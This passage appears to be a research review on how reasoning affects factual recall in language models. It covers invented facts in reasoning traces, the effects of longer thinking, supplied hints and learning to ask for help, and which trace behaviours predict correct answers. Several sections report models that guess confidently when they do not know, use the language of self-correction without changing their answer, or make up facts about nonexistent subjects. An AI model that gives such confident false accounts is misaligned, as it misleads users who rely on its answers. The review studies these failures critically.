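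The paper's main example of priming also shows how hard it is to separate recall from reasoning. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model named the wrong king. Its reasoning trace listed all ten kings, and the extraction step removed the fact that named the tenth. With the other nine in its prompt, the model correctly answered Birendra. With filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Facts about the earlier kings clearly helped, but listing them in order is also a way of breaking the problem into parts.

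Breaking recall into steps can help a lot when the knowledge is organised in levels. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, asked models what medical codes stand for. These codes form a hierarchy, from chapters down to individual procedures. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long reasoning trace, scored 54.1% when asked directly and 71.7% when told to work down through the levels. DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8% without that instruction. The instruction closed most of the gap between the two models, so V3 had apparently stored many of the answers it failed to give when asked directly. Working down through the levels is similar to setting subgoals, so subgoal setting may help with some kinds of recall even if it adds little for a question about a band and a club. Models can also be trained to recall in steps. Ying,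 Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, did this by rewarding models for writing linking facts that helped another model answer.

### Invented facts in the trace

A model that primes itself with facts it generates may generate false ones. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the traces, then compared traces with only correct facts to those with at least one incorrect fact.

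| Test | Correct answers after traces with only correct facts | Correct answers after traces with an incorrect fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Much of this difference could come from some questions being harder, because a model that knows little about a subject will both invent facts and give wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question, using questions with at least ten traces that contained an incorrect fact and ten that did not. They plotted accuracy after the first kind against accuracy after the second and fitted a line. Its slope should be 1 if the invented facts made no difference, but it was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

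The true effect may be smaller than those slopes suggest. Ten traces give only a rough estimate of accuracy, and random error in the horizontal-axis variable flattens a fitted line even when there is no effect. The comparison is also observational. A stronger test would be to insert a false fact into an otherwise unchanged trace and check whether the answer changes.

The pattern could still be used to improve accuracy. Choosing only traces whose facts were all correct would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This requires a reliable way to check the facts, and the team used web search rather than the model's memory.

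### Did checking or backtracking play a role?

Neither Calderon and colleagues nor Gekhman and colleagues counted how often a model checked or abandoned an answer. Repeated filler and a bare list of facts both improved recall, though neither contains written checks, so a model can get much of the benefit without writing out either habit. Checking and abandoning answers may still have helped during full reasoning, since the model could have tested and rejected several candidates before it arrived at the facts on the list.

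Checking might help when a model can recognise an answer that it cannot produce, as with the reversed multiple-choice questions. The model could list candidates and pick the one it recognises. Davidson and colleagues found the same advantage for recognition with invented facts. But these studies did not test whether models use recognition this way when they reason.

The evidence on backtracking is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues read 40 wrong answers about medical codes from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason by imitating R1. In 80% of them, the model used words such as "wait" but never really gave up its first guess, which is another case of a model using the language of self-correction without correcting itself. In the other 20%, it moved between several answers and settled on a wrong one. Because the sample contained only wrong answers, it cannot show how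 often backtracking succeeds.

Backtracking on factual questions may also do harm during training. GRPO reinforces all of a successful attempt, including any false claim the model made and then took back. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models on factual questions and collected false claims from attempts that ended in a correct answer. They later tested the models on those claims with multiple-choice questions. The models had become 4.83 percentage points more likely to choose the false claim, compared with 0.17 points for false claims about questions outside the training set.

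Retracting a claim made almost no difference. On trivia questions, the rise for retracted claims was within 0.18 points of the rise for claims the models had let stand. In mathematics, a mistake followed by a correction can help teach a model how to search, as the Countdown experiments showed. In factual training, though, the mistake is a false statement, which the model learns along with the correction. The experiment measured what models remember after training, but it did not test whether backtracking helped them answer the question at hand.

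### Did training on mathematics produce the effect?

A direct test would measure which facts a base model can recall before and after further training on mathematics alone. Calderon and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues instead used finished models, already trained on many kinds of material. The contrast between GPT-5 and the Gemma models suggests that training in thinking matters, but Calderon and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because the models also differ in size, data and other training.

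*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Switching reasoning on raised the score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, from 45.2% to 60.1% on the trivia test TriviaQA. But the score of the smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 rose only from 11.8% to 12.7%, although that model had learned to write long reasoning traces in training that was mostly mathematics and code. It may have stored too few of the tested facts for reasoning to help much.

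Ma and Hewitt also found that adding the instruction to think step by step raised recall by an average of 0.8 points across four reasoning models, while three of the four did slightly worse on mathematics. They infer that existing training had already brought out the models' best reasoning on mathematics, but not on recall. When they trained GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions with reinforcement learning, its TriviaQA score rose by another 9.9 points. The new traces were slightly longer but not visibly better reasoned, and in many of the newly correct cases the model reached the right answer sooner.

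Training can improve recall even when the model writes no reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on factual questions that the models had to answer immediately, and removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The untrained models could usually reach the same answers when given 256 attempts, so training had mostly made stored answers easier to retrieve. It did not help on SimpleQA, where the models rarely produced a correct answer before training. Better recall after reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to show that a model has carried over a reasoning habit, because these models improved without writing any reasoning.

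## Facts a model does not have: thinking longer, being told, or looking them up

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has stored, but it cannot retrieve one the model never learned. When a fact is missing, the model can keep thinking, use information someone supplies, or consult an outside source. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, found that thinking longer seldom made models more accurate on factual questions and often led to more wrong answers. Supplying or looking up information helped much more, although in some experiments the models also received hints about how to solve the problem. Standard training on mathematics does little to teach a model when it needs outside information, because the usual reward gives no credit for admitting ignorance.

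### Thinking longer

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of questions, without access to outside sources. SimpleQA questions each require a single obscure fact, FACTS Parametric questions resemble real search queries, and FRAMES questions combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. The researchers made the models think longer by changing an effort setting, changing a token budget or, for some open models, inserting the word "Wait" to keep them thinking. They told most models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

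Accuracy hardly changed for most models when they reasoned for longer. o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, but its scores barely changed on any of the tests. The Gemini 2.5 models gained more than six points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the smaller budget had often cut off their reasoning.

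Longer thinking mostly changed whether the models attempted an answer, and it often made wrong answers, which the researchers call hallucinations, more common. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. For GPT-OSS-20B, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers after longer thinking, but in 93% of the cases where it stopped answering wrongly, it declined to answer rather than finding the right answer.

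In one trace, GPT-OSS-20B wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then made up supporting details and presented the date as fairly certain, though it was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. On SimpleQA, they found that wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through low-effort traces but only 17% of the way through high-effort ones. However, the high-effort traces were over eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more text in them than in the low-effort traces.

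### Why switching thinking on still helped

An appendix to the same paper seems to contradict its title. It compares little or no thinking with the shortest ordinary amount of thinking, which averages about 190 to 620 tokens. The table gives the SimpleQA results, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct, without → with thinking | Wrong, without → with thinking | Share of attempted answers that were correct |
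|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8% → 9% |

The two results are compatible because a short period of thinking gives most of the benefit. Bi and colleagues found the same pattern on medical questions.

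The last column helps distinguish better recall from more guessing. GPT-5 attempted more questions and got a much larger share of its attempts right. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted many more questions with about the same success rate, although the additional questions were probably harder. The Qwen models answered about 4% correctly either way, which suggests that they had stored few of the facts.

### The limit on what thinking can add

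Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why thinking cannot fill a real gap. Suppose the correct answer is equally likely to be any of *m* candidates and cannot be inferred from other facts, like an obscure person's birthday. Everything the model writes depends only on the question, on chance and on what training left in the model. Its final answer therefore cannot contain more information about the truth than the model itself does:

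I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; p | c)

Here *c* is the question, *A* the correct answer, *R* the model's final answer and *p* the trained model. *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A standard result called Fano's inequality converts this into a minimum error rate:

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I(A; p | c) + log 2) / log m

If the model has no information about a birthday, *I* is 0 and *m* is 365, so the lower bound on its error rate is 88%. This bound is loose, since random guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time. Thinking longer changes neither *I* nor *m*, so it doesn't lower the bound.

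The argument does not cover facts that a model can work out from others. It also doesn't establish how much thinking a model needs to retrieve facts it has stored, so the argument cannot show that the tested models had reached their limits.

### Newer models

Giordano and Razniewski (*Beyond Questions*, 2026) prompted newer models to list as many facts as possible about each of 500 subjects from Wikipedia. They checked the statements against Wikipedia and up to 20 web documents per subject. Precision is the share of a model's statements that the sources support, and recall is the share of the sources' facts that the model's output includes. The F1 scores below combine precision and recall.

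| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.354 | 0.381 | 0.374 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.359 | 0.381 | 0.364 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.277 | 0.352 | 0.391 |

Effort made little difference to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 made 11 statements per subject at low effort and 23 at high effort. Its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, but its precision fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. These figures imply that the sources supported only about five of the 12 extra statements, though some of the others may have been true but missing from the sources.

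At low effort, Claude wrote a reasoning trace for only 60 of the 500 subjects, so its improvement is closer to the effect of switching thinking on than of thinking longer.

### Supplying the facts

Asking a model the same question with and without the relevant facts is a better test of whether it lacks them than comparing its scores on different benchmarks, which also differ in difficulty and subject. If the model answers correctly only when given the facts, it had probably lacked them or failed to use them. If it still fails with them, the failure has another cause.

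Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, varied the facts and the reasoning training separately. DeepSeek-R1 answered science questions, then extracted the general facts from its own reasoning traces. The researchers placed these facts before the questions when testing weaker models and, for comparison, also tested each model with facts from its own traces. They tested two models before and after fine-tuning them on R1's solutions to mathematics problems. LabBench, the second test in the table, covers practical biology.

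| Model | GPQA, own facts | GPQA, R1's facts | LabBench, own facts | LabBench, R1's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 47.2% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| The same after mathematics | 39.5% | 53.5% | 30.2% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1% | 43.6% | 34.4% | 42.3% |
| The same after mathematics | 36.2% | 53.8% | 34.8% | 45.6% |

On GPQA, R1's facts added 13 to 18 points and mathematics training added 5 to 10. On LabBench, R1's facts added 8 to 11 points, while mathematics training made almost no difference, except for Llama with R1's facts. In every case, a model with R1's facts and no mathematics training beat its mathematics-trained version without those facts.

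However, some of the "facts" are closer to answers. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which of four structures a gene therapy does not involve. The list from Qwen's own trace includes the statement that the process does not involve R-loops, one of the four options, and R1's list has a similar one. The researchers reviewed lists from 300 traces and found no leaked answers, but this example suggests that their standard was lenient. In another check, they mixed in facts from other questions on the same subject, and most of the benefit remained. That does not rule out leaks either, because the original facts were still in the list.

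Li and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence so far that training on mathematics can improve recall. The original Qwen model scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro when given facts from the mathematics-trained version's traces, compared with 59.0% with its own facts. Yet the two versions did about equally well on a multiple-choice quiz about those facts. The researchers conclude that mathematics training helped the model recall relevant facts it already knew. Another possibility is that the mathematics-trained version's lists of facts included more correct conclusions.

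Mathematics training gave little or no benefit on difficult questions that required no calculation. On 88 such questions, it raised Qwen's score from 12.5% to 13.6%, or one more correct answer, and left Llama's unchanged. Training on science and technical questions raised Qwen's score to 23.9%.

### A formula is not enough

A finance experiment shows that models can fail even when they are given the necessary knowledge. *FinEval-KR* (Dou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used 200 problems that each required a single formula.

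| Information supplied | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 58.0% | 64.5% |
| Question and the values to use | 72.4% | 80.5% |
| Question, values and formula | 85.9% | 92.5% |

When given everything it needed, GPT-4o still failed on 7.5% of the problems, although it only had to put the numbers into the formula and calculate. The researchers attribute these failures to errors in reasoning.

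GPT-4o rose from 64.5% to 92.5%. Of those 28 points, 16 came from being told which numbers to use and 12 from the formula. The paper treats the whole rise as an effect of knowledge, but the numbers were already in the question.

Supplying the values could also settle an ambiguity. The paper's example asks for the annual growth rate of an investment that grows from 50,000 to 67,000 yuan between the beginning of 2022 and 7 April 2025. The supplied values set the period at three years, which gives the expected answer of about 10.2%. The actual period is nearly 3.3 years, which gives 9.4%, so a model that counted the days carefully would get the problem wrong unless it was given the three-year figure.

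In a larger comparison of 18 models, Dou and colleagues had a judge model identify the knowledge missing from each wrong solution. The tested model then tried again with that knowledge. If it succeeded or made its first error at a later step, the researchers attributed the original error to missing knowledge. The published scores imply that this applied to about half of GPT-4o's errors. The true share may be lower, because a second attempt can succeed by chance and the added knowledge can reveal where the mistake was. In one example, the added knowledge included the fact that the calculation needed a monthly interest rate instead of an annual one.

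### Execution and knowledge bottlenecks

Thinking longer helps more when a model can use the time to find information. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions that normally require extensive searching. With a search tool, more computation raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved its wrong answers. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

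A model therefore needs to detect when to stop thinking and search. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a model gets stuck. In an execution bottleneck, the model can reach the solution by itself, but not reliably, while in a knowledge bottleneck it cannot reliably find or use the information it needs without outside help.

To estimate which applies, they stop a model partway through a problem and sample eight continuations from that point:

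V(s) = correct continuations / 8

Here *s* is the question plus the reasoning so far. The researchers call *s* execution-like if V(s) is above 0 and knowledge-like if it is 0.

One study tested eight small models from the Qwen and Gemma families on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. One of its experiments compared continuations after words such as "wait" and "maybe" with continuations in which the model could not use such words. Small models often produced expressions of doubt but benefited less from them than larger models did. The benefit came mainly at points where the model could already reach the right answer.

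In another experiment, the researchers interrupted failed solutions and added a prompt to double-check, a relevant hint from a stronger model, or a hint meant for a different problem. In knowledge-like states, the prompt to double-check helped a little, the relevant hint helped much more, and the irrelevant hint did little. Knowledge-like states were much more common in science than in mathematics. Larger models made better use of the relevant hints.

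The term "knowledge bottleneck" covers more than missing facts. In mathematics, the hints described the key strategy, so they supplied an idea more than a fact. Eight failures also do not prove that a model lacks anything, since a model with a 10% chance of success would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. When the researchers sampled up to 64 continuations, 28 of the 76 states with no success in the first eight produced at least one. Relevant hints still helped much more than prompts to double-check in those 28 states, so the distinction is useful in practice even though it cannot prove that a fact is absent.

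The choice of problems also raises doubt, because the setup kept only those that a model had solved in 25 to 75% of its attempts. If the experiment with hints used the same filter, the models could often solve these problems from scratch. Some knowledge-like states would then be wrong turns from which the model rarely recovered, and starting again might have helped as much as outside information.

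### Training a model to ask

Lee and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B to ask stronger models short questions while it reasoned, and named the result FlyBy-4B. The stronger models could not see the original problem. Fine-tuning on 475 examples first taught the model to ask questions and use the replies. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers and deducted for cost, so that the model would ask only when worthwhile.

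The team tested the model on 1,158 problems that the original model had solved in at most 4 of 16 attempts.

| Model or method | Correct with one attempt | Correct at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8% | 21.2% |
| Trained to reason better at points of uncertainty, without outside help | 4.5% | 21.6% |
| Able to ask, but not trained to | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| Trained to retrieve documents | 7.2% | 25.8% |
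| One question before reasoning, no training | 14.0% | 34.1% |
| FlyBy-4B | 16.9% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, no outside help | 22.0% | 41.6% |

Training more than tripled the model's single-attempt accuracy. Offering the tool without training helped much less, so a model has to learn to use outside help well. FlyBy-4B beat the larger Qwen3-14B, as the paper emphasises, but only with eight attempts. Many of the problems are multiple-choice, so eight attempts leave a lot of room for lucky guesses.

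The model also tended to ask at useful moments. On a sample of 50 problems, asking raised the success rate of later continuations by 5.3 percentage points, while more thinking from the same moments had essentially no effect. In one medical example, a patient with a mechanical heart valve had developed anaemia. The model asked what causes this, learned that blood can leak around the valve, and then worked out for itself which scan the patient needed. The reply raised the number of successful continuations from zero to seven out of eight.

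### Recognising that one does not know

A model has to recognise that it doesn't know an answer before it can decline to give one or look it up, and writing "maybe" does not replace that recognition. Giordano and Razniewski asked three models about 100 subjects that do not exist and told them to return an empty list for anything unknown. GPT-5.4 made 213 statements about 22 of the subjects, and DeepSeek V3.2 made 1,944 about 43.

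Under the usual reward for mathematics, a model gains nothing by admitting ignorance. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining to answer. If a wrong answer earned −1 instead, guessing would have the higher expected reward only when the model had more than a 50% chance of being right.

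Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems. Afterwards, the models declined to answer at most 8% of unanswerable mathematics problems and 16% of unanswerable factual questions. One problem left out information needed to identify a number erased from a blackboard. One trained model assumed there had originally been 18 numbers and answered 37.

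The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for declining those. Although the training used only mathematics, the habit carried over to factual questions. The models now declined 94%, 99%, 70% and 35% of the unanswerable ones, with the smallest model declining the fewest. Accuracy on answerable mathematics fell by at most five points on most tests, but by up to ten on one small competition set.

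It is less clear that the models had learned to recognise their own ignorance. Some of the factual questions were ones nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that declined every factual question would also have done well. Declining an answerable problem still earned no reward, so guessing remained the better policy when a model lacked the knowledge to solve it.

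A model's habit of admitting that it doesn't know can also depend on an explicit instruction. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left the instruction out of every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend including the instruction whenever developers want a model to admit that it doesn't know.

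## Which habits go with correct answers: 15,282 reasoning traces compared

The experiments on recall and missing facts rarely counted habits, so they could not show which ones accompany right answers. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) looked for nine kinds of behaviour in 15,282 traces and checked how strongly each was linked to right answers. Self-correction and expressed doubt were much more common in thinking models than in others, but were only weakly linked to right answers. Calibrated confidence and use of the right domain knowledge were strongly linked, though the labelling model could see the correct answer, which probably inflated the link. Self-correction looked considerably more useful when the team compared traces for the same question.

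### Nine behaviours and two measures

The team tested 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, eight that handle only text and seven that also handle images. Some were thinking models, which write a long trace before answering. Nearly all the others were instruct models, which usually answer more directly. The three text tests were MATH-500, LogiQA2 (logic problems in words) and MMLU-Pro, which requires the most knowledge. The image tests ranged from visual puzzles to questions that need specialist knowledge. Each model answered about 350 questions per test.

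GPT-4o received the question, the correct answer and the model's full response, and marked each behaviour as present or absent. The list of behaviours is much shorter than the 28 elements in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning* (2025), and it only partly matches the four habits studied in Countdown. Self-correction is close to backtracking, and planning is close to subgoal setting. No label covers verification by itself, and self-correction does not apply when a model checks a result and finds it right.

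The main measure, Behavioural Lift, is the difference in accuracy between traces with and without a behaviour *b*:

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

In the text models, 99.6% of answers were right when GPT-4o marked the confidence as calibrated, compared with 20.0% when it did not. The lift is the difference between the two, +79.6 percentage points. A lift near zero means that answers are right about as often with the behaviour as without it.

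The other measure, Recovery Rate, is the share of right answers among traces in which GPT-4o found at least one failure. For text models, the possible failures were factual errors, faulty logic, misread questions, knowledge gaps, skipped steps, reasoning invented to fit an answer, and lucky guesses.

### Frequent habits and predictive ones

The table shows how often each behaviour appeared on MMLU-Pro, and its lift across all three text tests.

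| Behaviour | Thinking models | Other models | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 44.5% | 7.1% | +12.4 |
| Hypothesis testing (considering alternatives) | 34.4% | 8.2% | +1.0 |
| Expressed doubt | 52.8% | 10.2% | −13.9 |
| Calibrated confidence (certainty matches the strength of the reasoning) | 40.9% | 46.7% | +79.6 |
| Use of the right domain knowledge | 53.4% | 54.4% | +80.3 |
| Awareness of missing information | 37.8% | 34.1% | +52.7 |
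| Keeping track of the goal | 72.3% | 76.0% | +52.5 |
| Citing evidence from the question | 71.6% | 80.3% | +49.1 |
| Planning | 86.9% | 83.8% | +26.3 |

The three behaviours that were much more common in thinking models had the lowest lifts. The image models showed a similar contrast, with lifts of +72.2 for calibrated confidence, +20.1 for self-correction and −16.1 for expressed doubt.

On MMLU-Pro, the thinking models corrected themselves about six times as often as the other models but were no more accurate (51.4% against 51.5%). GPT-4o found knowledge gaps in 41.6% of the thinking models' traces and 40.3% of the other models' traces. One would expect this if self-correction cannot supply missing facts, but the two groups also differed in factual knowledge. The thinking group included the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, which was built on a mathematics model,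 while the comparison group included a general Qwen model of the same size.

Some of the benefit of checking may appear under calibrated confidence, so the low lift of self-correction does not show that checking is useless. The paper gives three examples of calibrated confidence on mathematics problems, and in each the model checks its answer another way. When solving 2⁸ = 4ˣ, for instance, one model found x = 4, substituted it back, then confirmed it with logarithms.

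Doubting an answer without a useful check can lead a model to abandon a correct one. One problem asked for the smallest integer x for which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is a real number. The model correctly found 1, then wrote that the correct answer was 3, although the question didn't say so. It looked for a mistake in its work, found none, and still answered 3.

### Recovering from errors

On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o found faulty logic in 51.1% of the thinking models' traces and 41.4% of the other models'. But the thinking models also had a higher Recovery Rate, 16.8% against 6.3%, so the extra errors and extra recoveries roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, the Recovery Rates were 40.8% and 17.8%, and the thinking models were more accurate overall.

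Self-correction seems to matter most after an error. Among traces with at least one failure, the Recovery Rate was 39 points higher when the model had corrected itself. In one example, a model added up 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on to −100. It got −50 by grouping the terms one way and −51 by grouping them another way, so it recounted and found that it had left out the first 1.

On LogiQA2, thinking models had lower accuracy than the other models (54.1% against 58.4%) and a lower Recovery Rate (11.1% against 24.5%). Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that quickly recognizing an argument's structure helps on this test. The other models skipped necessary steps more often (in 34.2% of traces against 20.3%), and these shortcuts often led to correct answers.

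The Recovery Rate has a serious weakness because it counts lucky guesses as recoveries. In a lucky guess, the model reaches the right answer with wrong reasoning, so it has not repaired anything. Traces without a failure were right 96 to 99% of the time. This range and the published accuracies give a rough estimate of how many traces contained a failure but still ended in a right answer.

| Test | Thinking: right despite a failure | Thinking: lucky guesses | Others: right despite a failure | Others: lucky guesses |
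|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | about 12% | 7.9% | about 5% | 3.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | about 10% | 6.6% | about 3% | 2.7% |
| LogiQA2 | about 6% | 4.4% | about 13% | 11.8% |

All percentages are shares of all traces. If GPT-4o used the label only for right answers, at least two-thirds of the apparent recoveries were lucky guesses. Excluding those guesses, thinking models still recover more often on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, but the other models' advantage on LogiQA2 nearly disappears.

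### The same question, answered eight times

A habit can have a low lift because models use it mainly on hard questions. To test this, the team had the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times. For each problem, they compared the accuracy of traces with and without the habit, then averaged the differences.

| Behaviour | Lift across all text models | Same question, thinking version | Same question, instruct version |
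|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the right domain knowledge | +80.3 | +59.6 | +72.8 |
| Calibrated confidence | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Awareness of missing information | +52.7 | +18.7 | +15.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expressed doubt | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

In the thinking version, self-correction overtakes awareness of missing information and nearly matches calibrated confidence. The negative link between doubt and accuracy disappears, which suggests that doubt had mostly been a sign of hard questions. Nyandwi and colleagues emphasise that the broad ranking holds, but the change for self-correction is large. The comparison covers only one small model on mathematics. Each row also draws on a different subset of problems, because a problem counts only if some of its eight traces show the behaviour and others do not.

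Comparing answers to the same question also doesn't show whether the habits cause correct answers. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that happens to start with a good approach may both sound suitably confident and get the answer right.

Results from other studies are mixed. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controlled for the length of the trace and the question, and found no significant link between the density of self-corrections and accuracy in either of two sets of tasks. Hedging was denser in wrong traces in one set but did not differ significantly in the other. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), models sorted remarks from classroom discussions into categories, and used words such as "might" and "could" more often when they chose wrongly. Expressions of doubt may therefore help identify wrong answers outside mathematics, even if they don't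 improve the answers.

### Larger models

The team also compared thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3-VL, an image-capable model, at sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, the thinking version corrected itself in 64.0% of traces at the smallest size and 61.3% at the largest. Over the same range, the lift of self-correction fell from +30.0 to +5.9, and the lift of calibrated confidence rose from +57.7 to +68.7.

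Part of the fall in lift comes from combining the two versions. At 2 billion parameters, nearly all the self-corrections came from the thinking version, which was 18.3 points more accurate. If self-correction made no difference within either version, the combined lift would still be about 12 points. At 32 billion parameters, where the accuracy gap was only 1.7 points, the same calculation gives about 1 point. The rest of the lift also falls, from about 18 points to 5, possibly because the larger model had fewer mistakes to correct but revised its work almost as often.

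As model size increased, the share of the thinking version's traces that expressed doubt fell from 66.7% to 43.7%. The ranking of lifts also held in the visible responses of seven frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, where domain knowledge had a lift of +84.2, self-correction +14.1 and doubt −23.2. Those responses may leave out much of the models' reasoning.

### The labelling model knew the answer

GPT-4o had the correct answer when it rated whether a model's confidence was calibrated and whether its domain knowledge was appropriate. If it rated the same reasoning higher when the model's answer was right, both lifts would be too high.

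GPT-4o's calibration labels are suspect. A model that expresses doubt when its reasoning is weak should count as calibrated even if its answer is wrong. Doubt appeared in 30.8% of the text models' wrong traces, but GPT-4o marked only 0.6% of wrong traces (about 17 of 3,150) as calibrated. Part of the gap may come from models that expressed doubt and then gave a wrong answer confidently. Still, GPT-4o seems to have used the label almost as a test of whether a model was both confident and right.

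Research on AI judges makes this kind of bias plausible. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a study of clinical timelines in which models' judgements shifted when they were given the outcome. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores faulty steps and considers only the result. For example, a judge might accept the argument that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false cue from a supposed expert led a judge to mark a database migration as failed, even though the judge had confirmed that it was complete.

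Domain knowledge and awareness of missing information are also hard to separate from correctness, because noticing something can be the same as solving the question. One LogiQA2 question presents the argument that left-handed people are not especially accident-prone because most household accidents involve right-handed people, and asks for its flaw. The model noticed that the argument ignores how many people are right-handed. This is the correct answer, and GPT-4o labelled it awareness of missing information.

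Nyandwi and colleagues ran several checks, which meet some of these objections.

| Check | Result | Objection it meets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other AI judges labelled 600 MATH-500 traces | 84–89% average agreement with GPT-4o | The labels reflect one judge's quirks | Judges may share a bias |
| The team checked 120 text traces by hand | 95.1% agreement on six behaviours | GPT-4o labelled carelessly | Whether knowing the answer affected the labels |
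| Random changes to up to 20% of labels | Ranking almost unchanged | Random mistakes produced the ranking | Errors that favour right answers |
| Comparison of traces of similar length | Broad pattern remained | Longer traces simply contain more habits | Other differences between traces |
| Comparison of answers to the same question | Calibrated confidence still had a clear advantage | Hard questions explain everything | Whether the habit caused success |

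Raw agreement can overstate a judge's reliability when most labels are easy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect, averaged between 0.46 and 0.56 across all behaviours. It was higher for calibrated confidence, at 0.56 to 0.81.

The team also argued that the calibrated-confidence label depends on the reasoning as well as the answer, because GPT-4o assigned it to only 3.4% of the text models' lucky guesses but 95.9% of their sound traces. However, GPT-4o assigned all the labels for a trace in one reading, so its overall assessment of the trace could have influenced each one.

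In the team's most independent check, a simple classifier using Qwen3-4B's internal activity could partly predict the calibration label even among right answers, so the label reflects something beyond correctness. There were too few calibrated wrong answers to run the same check on wrong answers. The most direct test would be to have the judge label traces without seeing the answer, but the paper reports no such run.

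*From Stories to Features* (2026) measures uncertainty from the internal activity of Qwen3-8B instead of using a judge. On GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500, correct traces were less uncertain and became sharply more confident near the end, while incorrect ones stayed uncertain. This supports a link between confidence and correctness, and it makes the near-absence of calibrated wrong answers more surprising, since doubt that lasts to the end of a wrong trace is often appropriate. A feature for honestly admitting ignorance was stronger in incorrect traces, although awareness of missing information had a high lift in the other study. The two may differ because a model can recognise that a question lacks information without lacking knowledge itself.

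These findings concern written traces, which may not reflect how a model reached its answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the researcher William Merrill warns that nothing guarantees a trace is meaningful. The experiments in which filler text improved recall support his warning.

### Asking for different habits

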